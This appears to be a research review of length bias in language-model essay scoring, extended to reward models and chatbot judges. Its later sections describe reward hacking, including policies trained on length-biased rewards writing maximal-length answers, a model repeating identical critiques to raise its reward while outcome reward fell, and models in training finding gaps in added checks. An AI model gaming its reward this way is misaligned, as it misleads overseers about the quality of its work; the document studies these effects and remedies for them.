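Results for zero-shot scoring vary widely. In *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 65 studies from January 2022 to August 2025 and found QWK values from 0.00 to 0.97. The studies used different essays, rubrics, instructions and models, so the reason for the range is hard to identify.

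In November 2026, Rangel and Davalos compared 22 models under the same conditions. Each model received the official ASAP 2.0 rubric, an instruction to use only that rubric, and one essay at a time. The 18 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, scored 1,000 essays each.

Among the open-weight models, GLM-5.2 had the highest QWK, at 0.604. The median was 0.481 and the lowest was 0.268. Model size made little difference. Gemma-4-31B did about as well as GLM-5.2 with a twenty-fourth of the parameters.

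The rank correlation between essay length and score was 0.73 for the human raters. For the models it ranged from 0.24 to 0.51, with a median of 0.42. Compared with the raters, all 18 models tended to be generous to short essays and harsh on long ones:

| Essays | Average human score | Median model's error | Implied model average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest fifth (up to 234 words) | 1.88 | +0.52 | 2.40 |
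| Longest fifth (478 words or more) | 4.07 | −0.78 | 3.29 |

From the shortest fifth to the longest, the human average rises by 2.2 points and the model average by only about 0.9.

The worst disagreements follow the same pattern. On 36 essays, at least two thirds of the models differed from the human score by two points or more. The 24 essays they scored lower than the raters did had a median length of 674 words, about twice the usual. The 12 they scored higher had a median of 236 words. Either the models scored long, well-developed essays too low or the raters scored them too high.

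Rangel and Davalos ran the four proprietary models, all from Anthropic, on only the first 50 essays. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 0.748 and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 0.734, about the level of agreement between human raters. With so few essays, these figures are imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for Fable runs from 0.59 to 0.85. Still, they are a reason not to assume that the results for open-weight models, which include all the length figures above, apply to the strongest models available.

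### Why a weak correlation with length can mislead

Rangel and Davalos call the pattern "length insensitivity", but some of it would appear even in a model with no particular bias for or against length.

All the models rarely gave extreme scores. They gave a 2, 3 or 4 to 97% of the essays, while the human raters gave those scores to 85%. The raters mostly gave short essays low scores and long essays high scores, so a model that stays near the middle will overrate the short ones and underrate the long ones. A program that gave every essay a 3 would overrate the shortest fifth by 1.12 points and underrate the longest fifth by 1.07.

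Staying near the middle does not by itself explain the low rank correlation, which depends mainly on the order of the essays. Random error can explain it, however. Suppose a model's scores are the human scores plus noise that has nothing to do with length. Then

$$r_{\text{model, length}} = r_{\text{model, human}} \times r_{\text{human, length}}$$

The median correlation between model scores and human scores was 0.53. If model scores were a noisy copy of the human scores, their expected correlation with length would be 0.53 × 0.73, or 0.39. This estimate is slightly low because the human scores also contain random error. If model scores are instead a noisy copy of what two raters would agree on, dividing by the correlation between raters raises the estimate to as much as 0.52. The actual median correlation between model scores and length was 0.42, which lies between these two estimates. Most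 of the gap between 0.42 and the human correlation of 0.73 could therefore exist because the models agree poorly with the raters in general.

The same calculation works for an older study. In 2024, Kundu and Barbosa had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 score two sets of essays from the original ASAP collection. Their correlations with length differed so much that the two models seemed to have opposite attitudes to it:

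| Model and essays | Raters and length | Model and raters | Expected for model and length | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, set 1 (computers) | 0.74 | 0.23 | 0.17–0.24 | 0.20 |
| GPT-3.5, set 7 (patience) | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.11–0.16 | 0.00 |
| Llama 2, set 1 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.44–0.61 | 0.66 |
| Llama 2, set 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.24–0.33 | 0.45 |
| Median of 18 models, ASAP 2.0 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.39–0.52 | 0.42 |

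(The human figures for sets 1 and 7 are for the first of two raters.)

Kundu and Barbosa conclude that GPT-3.5 was less lenient toward longer essays than the human raters and Llama 2 were. But on set 1, GPT-3.5's scores correlate with length about as much as expected, given how little they agree with the raters' scores. On both sets, Llama 2's scores correlate with length more than their agreement with the raters' scores would predict, although the model never saw the raters' scores. Its higher scores for long essays therefore did not come simply from copying the raters' preferences.

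If language models' scores correlate weakly with length mainly because they agree weakly with the raters' scores, the correlation with length should rise as models improve. A model whose scores correlated with the raters' at 0.75, roughly where the best proprietary models seem to be, would correlate with length at 0.55 or more even if it gave length no more weight than the other models do.

#### Essays on which the model followed length more than raters did

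In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, Kucia and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model, on three collections of essays. ASAP 2.0 has one holistic score for each essay. The other two, DREsS and ELLIPSE, contain essays by English learners and have separate scores for different aspects of the writing.

| Collection | Human scores and length | Model scores and length |
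|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| DREsS | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| ELLIPSE | 0.18 | 0.33 |

On ELLIPSE, length accounted for 11% of the variance in the model's scores but only 3% in the human scores. Noise can't explain the difference, because it would only have weakened the correlation. The model either gave credit for length itself or gave more credit than the raters did for something that longer essays have more of.

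Across the three collections, the correlation between essay length and score ranges from 0.33 to 0.47 for the model and from 0.18 to 0.71 for the human raters, so the raters account for most of the change between collections. Kucia and colleagues argue that the model followed the rubric more strictly than the raters did on ASAP 2.0, but the ELLIPSE results make that hard to accept as a general rule. Five of the six aspects that ELLIPSE raters scored concern the language itself, such as grammar and vocabulary, and human scores for these aspects may depend less on how much a student has to say.

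In the study by Rangel and Davalos, the correlation between essay length and human scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.80 across seven writing prompts. The correlation between length and the models' scores was only weakly related to the human one. The models agreed best with the raters on the prompts where the two correlations were closest.

#### Very small models

Some schools can't send students' writing to an outside company, so they need models that run on their own computers. In *How Far Can Sub-3B Open Language Models Go in Zero-Shot Essay Scoring*, Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested four models that fit on an ordinary graphics card, using 1,199 essays from the original ASAP collection. The best setup reached an average QWK of 0.388, below both the 0.523 of a length-only baseline and the 0.769 between human raters on the same essays.

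(That baseline is weaker than others on ASAP essays because of how they built it. They gave the shortest essay for each prompt the lowest score and the longest the highest, and spaced the rest evenly by length. One unusually long essay can then push down the scores of all the others.)

When the models gave a single overall score, they graded longer essays more harshly. Qwen2.5-1.5B overrated the shortest quarter of the essays by 22% of the score range and underrated the longest quarter by 7%. Nguyen and colleagues warn that in a classroom this would penalize the students who write the most.

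Asking for a separate score for each quality, such as organization or use of the source, and then stretching the averages over the whole scale removed much of this slope. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the error then ranged from +8% on the shortest essays to +3% on the longest. The paper presents this as an improvement, and it is one if the goal is agreement with raters. But when the error is the same at every length, the model's scores rise with length as steeply as the raters' scores do. If the raters give too much credit for length, the model's improved scores do too.

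### Calibration brings the length incentive back

Zero-shot scores that bunch in the middle of the scale are of limited use to a school. Rangel and Davalos therefore tested a correction that needs only a few human-scored essays. It predicts the human score from *m*, the average score from the three best models, and from the logarithm of the word count. In one of their runs with 100 human-scored essays, the formula came out as

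$$s = -6.91 + 0.57\,m + 1.39\ln(\text{words})$$

Five cut-points, at 1.83, 2.52, 3.43, 4.08 and 5.03, convert *s* into a score from 1 to 6. Rangel and Davalos give the example of a 610-word essay to which all three models gave a 3. The natural logarithm of 610 is 6.41, so *s* is −6.91 + 1.71 + 8.91, or 3.71. (Rangel and Davalos give 3.68, presumably because they did not round the coefficients first.) Since *s* is above three of the cut-points, the essay gets a 4, compared with a human score of 5.

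On the essays they had not used for calibration, the average results with 100 human-scored essays were:

| Information used | QWK with human scores |
|---|---|
| Three best models, with cut-points | 0.621 |
| Word count alone, with cut-points | 0.688 |
| Three best models and word count, with cut-points | 0.758 |

Word count alone predicted human scores better than every open-weight model, calibrated or not. Adding the models to word count improved the predictions considerably, so the models' scores reflect some aspect of quality that length does not capture. The combination agreed with human raters about as well as raters agree with each other, and its agreement reached 0.716 with only 25 human-scored essays.

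The formula also gives students a reason to write more. Doubling the number of words adds 1.39 × ln 2, or 0.96, to *s* if the models' scores stay the same. The 610-word essay would go from 3.71 to 4.68 at 1,220 words and get a 5. Nor does a student have to double the length to benefit. These are the approximate lengths at which an essay reaches each final score:

| Final score | Words needed if the models give a 3 | Words needed if the models give a 4 |
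|---|---|---|
| 2 | 157 | 104 |
| 3 | 258 | 171 |
| 4 | 497 | 330 |
| 5 | 793 | 527 |
| 6 | 1,571 | 1,043 |

The median essay in ASAP 2.0 has 345 words. If all three models give it a 3, its final score is also 3. With the same model scores, about 150 more words would raise the final score to 4, as would a one-point increase from all three models.

Padding might lower the models' scores, but doubling an essay's length would still raise the formula's score unless the average model score fell by more than about 1.7 points (0.96/0.57), which would be a severe penalty.

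Longer essays are often better in ways that the models do not detect. The coefficient of 1.39 includes this difference in quality, so it does not measure how biased the raters were. Using length to estimate the undetected quality gives a reasonable guess for an honest essay but a wrong one for a padded essay, and the formula cannot distinguish between them.

Rangel and Davalos acknowledge that calibration based on length can reward wordiness, and they advise against using length as a scoring feature for consequential decisions. They also suggest that a school could have teachers score a few dozen essays and then fit the combined formula to them, which is consistent with their advice only if little depends on the scores. Leaving out the word count would remove the explicit reward for length, but it would also have lowered QWK by 0.14 in this test, so anyone who judges a scoring system by its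 agreement with raters would be strongly tempted to keep it.

The formula also has a practical problem, because the number of words that goes with a 4 on one prompt may go with a 3 on another. When fitted to six of the prompts and applied to the seventh, the combined formula worked well on average (0.74), but it reached only 0.63 on the prompt about car-free cities, whose essays were the longest. The best model reached 0.70 on that prompt without calibration.

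### What happens when someone pads the essay

These correlations don't show how a model would score a padded essay. For the typical open-weight model on ASAP 2.0, a correlation of 0.42 corresponds to a rise of about 0.18 points per 100 words, compared with 0.5 points for the human raters. Adding 200 words of padding would raise the model's score by 0.36 points if length itself caused the whole rise, and not at all if the rise came entirely from the better content of longer essays. Ordinary essays also offer little evidence of how a model would score one with the same paragraph copied three times, because students seldom do this.

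Experiments on neural scorers that learned from human scores mostly found them easy to fool. Kabra and colleagues lengthened ASAP essays by up to 25% by adding song lyrics, political speeches, well-known facts, sentences from unrelated Wikipedia articles, or repeated sentences from the essay itself. They used the same five systems as in their BABEL test. Unrelated additions raised scores on average. In one example, adding a sentence or two about aerobic and anaerobic exercise to a student's essay on the mood of a memoir raised one system's score from 2 to 3 out of 4.

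In the same study, 200 people rated altered essays, including some with deleted or shuffled sentences. On a 10-point scale, they lowered the scores by about 3 to 4 points. The software raised the average by a point on some tests and lowered it by no more than 2 on others. The human drop is probably larger than it would be in a real exam, because these raters knew the original essay's score and exam raters see only the padded version.

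Singla and colleagues offer an explanation for the software's behavior. In the systems they studied, a few words largely determined the score, whatever the context, so irrelevant sentences do little to lower the score as long as those words remain. *Neural Automated Essay Scoring and Coherence Modeling for Adversarially Crafted Input* (2018) similarly reports that neural scorers were poor at recognizing when grammatical sentences did not follow from one another.

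Newer fine-tuned models can have the same weakness. Ravindran and Choi found that adding a second copy of the text raised the scores these models gave. Walsh and Ivan found that the same trick lowered scores in a system that used GPT-5 models. Adding a sentence that named the skill the question tested left that system's average score almost unchanged (3.09 against 3.11).

Walsh and Ivan's system also learned from human scores, so training a scorer on human ratings does not always let padding raise scores. The effect of padding seems to depend on what information the fitted part of the system receives. Walsh and Ivan first had the language models judge whether a response showed particular behavior, such as suggesting a way to resolve a conflict. A regression then learned from 26,571 human-scored responses how much weight to give these judgments. The regression did not receive the text, so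 repeating a suggestion, which adds no new one, could raise the score only by changing a judgment.

The system's scores did depend on whether a response fit its question. When Walsh and Ivan paired responses with questions about a different skill, the average score fell from 3.11 to 1.69. The padding results are therefore unlikely to come from a system whose scores barely change whatever the input.

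The result still may not apply to essays. The original responses averaged two or three sentences, and even when doubled they were shorter than most school essays. Repetition is easy to notice at that length, and the test measured personal skills rather than writing. A student padding a 300-word essay would also be more likely to use new wording than to paste in a second copy.

The obvious next experiment is to pad full-length essays and have zero-shot models score them. Rangel and Davalos and Kucia and colleagues scored essays only as the students had written them, and Nguyen and colleagues say that they did not test deliberate changes in length. At list prices, scoring 1,000 essays cost Rangel and Davalos between $0.12 and $7.20, depending on the model, and scoring padded copies would cost only a little more. Other kinds of added text deserve a test too, because *Machine-Assisted Grading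 of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) reports that additions other than padding can also raise a language model's score.

### How large tests use the technology

Makers of high-stakes tests have been cautious about letting a language model alone decide a score. Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) describe three approaches in *Inside the Scorer*. Some testing companies combine software with human raters and leave the final score to the raters. Others use software that measures features chosen by people, as ETS did with e-rater. The GRE combines these two approaches, using e-rater to check a human score. The third approach, which the Duolingo English Test uses, is to give language models a limited role.

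Duolingo divides writing ability into several parts and measures each with its own set of features. A language model may supply some of these features, but each feature counts toward only one part of the score, so Duolingo can say how much each part contributed. A 2026 report on the test, which Huang and colleagues quote, argues that scoring essays directly with a neural network "cedes both control and verifiability".

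This design limits the effect of a length bias in any one feature, since each feature affects only its own part of the score. The features could still be biased, however. ETS also gave e-rater separate features for organization and development, and together they largely reproduced the word count. Duolingo would have to check how padding an essay changes each feature and each part of the score.

Huang and colleagues ran an experiment with answers from BESTEP, a Taiwanese test of academic English that human raters score. They had a language model damage good answers in one respect at a time, such as grammar or vocabulary, while keeping the length within 10% of the original. They compared a scoring model's internal activity on the good and damaged answers to find a pattern of activity for each quality. They then strengthened one pattern at a time while the model scored a damaged answer.

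Strengthening the grammar pattern helped an answer with damaged grammar only slightly more than strengthening the vocabulary pattern did, by about 2% of the effect. The difference should have been much larger if the model judged each quality separately. The patterns seemed to act mostly on one general assessment of quality, much as human raters' scores for different qualities tend to rise and fall together. If a model's general assessment improves with length, asking it about grammar or organization separately may not stop length from affecting its judgments.

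Huang and colleagues tested 25 fairly small models that had not been trained to follow instructions, so the models in operational tests may separate these qualities better. Agreement with raters would not show whether they do, since the qualities were no easier to control separately in the seven models whose scores correlated with the raters' at 0.6 or more.

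## What the essay-scoring record shows about AI graders that reward length

Language models now grade other models' answers as well as students' work. A reward model is a program that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to score new answers. Developers use those scores to train chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They also ask ordinary language models, called judges in this role, which of two answers is better, often to rank chatbots. Verbosity bias is a preference for longer answers even when they are no better.

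Essay scoring looks like a precedent for both kinds of grader. The argument has four premises:

1. Human judgments of quality rise with length.
2. A grader fitted to those judgments learns length as a proxy for quality.
3. Tests of agreement on ordinary texts don't expose the proxy, because length and quality rarely come apart in them.
4. Someone whom the grader rewards then supplies length without quality.

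If all four hold for AI graders, a developer who trains a chatbot on a reward model's scores should expect long, empty answers, even if those scores agree with people's.

This argument is an inference from two mostly separate literatures. Rangel and Davalos come closest to making it. They note that zero-shot essay scores depend less on length than human scores do, the opposite of what researchers have found for judges of chatbot answers. But they compare two current uses of language models and don't argue from the history of e-rater. In *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) makes a related comparison between reward models and the metrics researchers use to evaluate AI systems, and argues that the two fields repeat each other's mistakes, including reliance on spurious correlations, because they have little contact.

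### The premises in the essay record

The evidence firmly supports the first premise as a claim about correlation. It is less certain that raters give credit for length itself, and the best experimental evidence that they do comes from padded peer reviews rather than essays.

The second premise usually held. ETS kept word count out of the first e-rater, but its scores still added little to what length predicted. Several later versions followed length more closely than human raters did. The exception is the system that Walsh and Ivan tested, which also learned from human scores but marked down duplicated text. A grader fitted to human scores therefore learns to reward length if it can use length as a shortcut through its inputs, and developers have some control over whether it can.

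The third premise has the strongest support, since long weak essays and short strong ones are rare. *AI-generated Essays* (2024) adds a case in which the writers changed. E-rater agreed well with human raters on essays by people, but it tended to score essays by language models higher than human raters did. The paper attributes this to the essays' mix of almost faultless language and shallow content, which e-rater's features can't handle. A chatbot in training is also a new kind of writer, and its writing keeps changing.

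The usual statistics can miss a length bias even when it is large. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on language model ratings, demonstrates this with simulated scores that have a length effect built in. Five steps of reliability analysis did not detect the effect. A sixth step did, by regressing the gap between the model's score and the human score on length:

$$\text{model score} - \text{human score} = a + b \times \text{length}$$

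The slope *b* was 0.23 points for each standard deviation of length. Anyone with human scores for the same texts can run this check. But it measures only how much more the model rewards length than people do, so it would miss a bias that the model had copied exactly from its raters.

The evidence for the fourth premise is patchy. Some students tried to raise their scores by writing as much as they could on the SAT, copying paragraphs in Utah, or memorizing templates for the Pearson test. How much they gained is mostly unknown, and ETS found no evidence that memorized filler had raised scores on the GRE.

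### Reward models

The premises held almost exactly for early reward models. *A Long Way to Go* (2023), by Singhal and colleagues, found that increases in reward during RLHF came largely from longer answers. A reward based only on length, similar to the length-only baseline in essay scoring, reproduced most of the improvement from RLHF. Singhal and colleagues traced the problem mainly to the reward models, which had learned length biases from the preference data.

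In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is still true. They used grade-school math problems because a solution can grow longer and stay correct. They had a language model solve each problem 100 times, then took one correct solution (171 words on average) and one incorrect solution (184 words). The same model then rewrote the correct solution with more explanation and context, raising its average length to 477 words. Five reward models scored all three versions. A reward model with no length bias should score the short and long correct solutions above the incorrect one equally often.

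| Reward model | Prefers the correct solution when it is short | Prefers the correct solution when it is long |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-based model (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The oldest model could not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length, so its 83.7% must come from the added text. It would presumably favor a long incorrect solution just as readily, but the experiment didn't include any.

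The four newer models make the opposite mistake and favor shorter answers. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this can overcorrect. AllenAI's model did little better than chance when the correct solution was the wordy one. The second premise is therefore out of date in its simple form, although length still affects all five models' scores.

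#### What ordinary answers would have shown

On RewardBench 2, a standard collection of answers for testing reward models, Skywork-Llama-8B tends to score longer answers higher, with a rank correlation of 0.27 between length and score. But it scores math solutions lower when they are padded. The longer answers in the collection may simply be better, or the model may treat math differently. Either way, anyone who used the correlation to predict the effect of padding on the math solutions would have been wrong.

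*PIKA* (2025) reports a similar correlation, 0.31, between reward and length for five candidate answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The longest candidate won on 30.8% of the prompts, compared with 20% expected by chance.

The third premise also holds up. Fein and colleagues devised a correction for length that raised AllenAI's accuracy on the long solutions from 56.2% to 75.5% and lowered the oldest model's from 83.7% to 46.6%. Yet the average accuracy of the five models on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. Although an average can hide opposite changes in individual models, a benchmark whose average barely changes when a bias is removed is unlikely to have revealed that bias.

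#### What models do when length pays

The evidence for the fourth premise is better for AI than for students, because researchers can observe all of an AI's training. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) describes a small model trained on scores that rose strongly with length. By step 60, the model was writing the maximum of 1,024 tokens.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a trick similar to one familiar to Utah's examiners. The researchers rewarded a model for writing critiques that matched those of human critics. When the reward depended on how many of the human critics' points the model covered, it wrote far too many critiques. After the researchers switched to a more balanced measure, the model began repeating identical critiques late in training. Its reward for matching the critics rose while its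 reward for the final outcome fell.

Length may be only the means by which a model exploits a deeper fault in its grading. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls length "the vehicle, not the cause". In the study, training a model with points for meeting separate rubric criteria made its answers to medical questions less appropriate. A variant with answers 42% shorter was no better. Changing the weights of the criteria didn't help either, leaving appropriateness at 25.3, compared with 54.1 before training. Having a judge consider the criteria together instead of adding up points helped.

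E-rater, which also added up separate features, had the same weakness.

### Judges of chatbot answers

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues described verbosity bias as one of three biases in language models that judge chatbots. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested judges from 2024 and 2026 on the same prompts, so its results show how that bias has changed.

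They used 500 math and science questions, each with two correct answers, one clearer and more coherent than the other. In one test the worse answer had padding, and in another the better answer did. The instructions told every judge to ignore length. Judges sometimes change their minds when they see an identical prompt twice, so Lukassen and colleagues subtracted those changes:

$$\text{excess} = \text{share of verdicts that survive a repeat} - \text{share that survive the padding}$$

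If a judge repeats 98% of its verdicts on identical prompts but only 88% after the padding, the excess is 10 changed verdicts in 100. Lukassen and colleagues call this excess a bias only if its whole 95% confidence interval is above 5 in 100.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker of the two older judges, scored padded answers higher. All five judges from 2026 (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B) scored them lower, and met the definition of bias when the better answer was padded. The benchmark that Lukassen and colleagues adapted had padded only the worse answer, so a judge that marks down padding would look accurate on it. They also tested cheaper models that return a probability for each answer instead of text. One, Jev, kept practically all its verdicts when the worse answer grew longer but only 91% when the better one did.

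This may not be a bias, because the two answers were equally correct and differed in clarity. Padding may have made the better answer the less clear one, which would make it reasonable for a judge to switch to the other. The result is still strong evidence that current judges don't reward this kind of padding.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found that slightly older models differed in their preference for length. The main test paired 50 answers with versions about 2.8 times as long that added no new facts. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer version minus the share in which it chose the shorter one, so 0 means no preference.

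| Judge | Preference for the longer version |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

With 50 pairs, a score of −0.12 is a difference of only six pairs, so Claude's preference for the shorter version is uncertain. Soumik also paired 25 complete answers with copies cut to about 40% of their length. All five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time, so even those that favored filler could detect missing content.

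The effect of padding also depends on its kind. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), judges marked down obvious filler, but in every pair GPT-4o-mini preferred the answer with an authoritative-sounding, empty elaboration. The paper concludes that verbosity bias is a preference for apparent substance rather than for length. That fits the padded peer reviews, whose scores rose most on whether they covered everything they should. A judge that marks down crude filler may still fail to detect better padding.

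Longer answers still tend to win when nobody has padded them. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges compare summaries of 200 news articles. The longer summary won 74% of the decided pairs, though the average gap between winner and loser was only 13 or 14 words. When the researchers held every summary to about 10% of its article's length, the longer one won 57%. The average gap was then about one word, which is too small to affect a judgment, so some of the remaining preference probably comes from something else correlated with length.

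*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) finds the same tendency in medicine, where an answer twice as long ranked about 1.3 places higher. Neither result shows that adding words to a given answer would help it.

### Where the comparison weakens

A student writes one essay against the clock and doesn't see the score until it is too late to change anything. A model in training can write many answers to the same prompt and shift toward the ones that score best. If reward and length correlate at ρ among those answers, and both follow a normal curve, the best-scoring of *n* answers exceeds the average length by

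$$\text{extra length} = \rho \times m_n \ \text{standard deviations}$$

where *m*<sub>n</sub> is the expected value of the highest of *n* random draws from a standard normal curve. For 64 answers it is about 2.3. Fein and colleagues found that reward and length correlated at about 0.10 on average, ignoring the sign, among 64 answers to the same prompt. A positive correlation of that size adds only 0.23 standard deviations. A correlation of 0.6 would add 1.4. Training then starts again from the new average, so a small preference for length can add up over hundreds of steps. The essay record offers nothing like this, and in this respect it probably understates the risk.

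The essay-scoring record also understates the risk because people checked many essay scores, including those on the GRE. A reward model exists to save people from reading every answer, so a trick that raises the reward can persist until somebody examines the finished model.

Length is a more legitimate sign of quality in a timed essay than in a chatbot's answer, because writing 400 good words in half an hour takes fluency, while a chatbot can easily produce any number of words. A chatbot's longer answers may still contain more information. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues divide a judge's preference into desirability, which includes correctness and doesn't depend on length, and the amount of information, which does. A judge that rewards information will tend to favor longer answers even if it has no bias toward length itself.

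The zero-shot essay graders that Rangel and Davalos tested are the clearest counterexample to a general rule that AI graders overvalue length. Nobody fitted them to raters' scores, so the second premise doesn't apply. The median model's scores correlated with human scores at 0.53, and still at 0.36 after adjusting for length. The essay-scoring precedent therefore applies better to reward models and fine-tuned scorers than to a model that only receives a rubric.

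### Three remedies and what the essay record suggests about them

#### Removing length

Leaving word count out of e-rater, the most obvious remedy for length bias, achieved little because other features contained the same information. Newer methods for reward models try to remove the information itself. *ODIN* (2024) trains a reward model with two outputs, one that tracks length and one that must be unrelated to it, then discards the length output. In its tests, this almost eliminated the correlation between reward and length.

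Fein and colleagues edit a finished reward model instead. Inside the model, a long list of numbers *h* represents each answer. Subtracting the average list for short correct solutions from the average for long ones gives a direction *p*, scaled to length 1, that stands for wordiness. The correction removes the part of *h* that lies along it:

$$h_{\text{corrected}} = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

The correction shrank the accuracy gap between short and long solutions from 25 percentage points to about 6 for AllenAI's model. The oldest model's accuracy was about 46% on both short and long solutions, below the 50% expected from guessing. With the effect of wordiness removed, its scores gave no useful information about these problems. The correction made no significant difference to Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy on the long solutions.

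In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee add pairs of answers to the training data to separate content from wordiness. Bejar's proposal to train human raters with essays of different lengths at every score level uses the same idea. The essay record supports this approach, since ordinary texts contain too few examples of this kind for a grader to learn from. The newer reward models show that the approach can go too far, so developers need to test the grader afterwards on padded versions of both good and bad answers.

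#### Detecting known tricks

The BABEL detector caught essays from the generator it was built to detect, and the template detector for the Pearson test worked until test-takers found new templates. Reward models get similar fixes. After its model learned to repeat critiques, *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* added an instruction for the grader to check for repeated arguments first.

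Such a check is worth adding, but in RLHF the model would be trained against it. Test-takers needed online forums to learn that the Pearson detector had changed, whereas a model in training would find gaps in the check by trying many answers. Empty elaborations like those GPT-4o-mini preferred might get through.

#### Correcting scores for length

Some chatbot rankings adjust for length statistically. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic ranking, introduced length-controlled win rates for this purpose. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) describes the version in another ranking, Arena-Hard, which estimates the strength of each chatbot and the effect of length together. In outline,

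$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_A - \theta_B + \gamma d)}}$$

where θ is a chatbot's strength, *d* is the relative difference in length and γ is the advantage that goes with being longer. The ranking uses only the strengths.

If better answers tend to be longer, γ includes some of the effect of quality, a problem that also affected Chodorow and Burstein's comparison of e-rater with word count. On the ASAP 2.0 essays, human scores rise by about half a point per 100 words. Subtracting that amount would lower the score of a 610-word essay by 1.3 points relative to one of median length, however good its extra paragraphs were.

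*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) estimated how much scores change with length by having two models answer the same cases under three prompts that varied how wordy they were. For standardized cases, it adjusts the scores of responses longer or shorter than 1,151 characters. Because the same models answer the same cases each time, the estimate depends less on differences in ability, although a wordier answer can still contain more useful detail.

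Fixed length penalties are cruder. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), penalizing long reasoning during training shortened the reasoning, but accuracy fell from 24.6% to 20.9%.

If the task allows it, setting a length limit removes the need to estimate any of this, as it would on a timed essay test. Language models are not good at keeping to a limit unaided. In the study by Zarei and colleagues, between 7% and 60% of first drafts came within a tenth of the target length, depending on the model. The researchers had a program count the words and send each draft back with the numbers until it fit, which worked for all but four of the 800 summaries.
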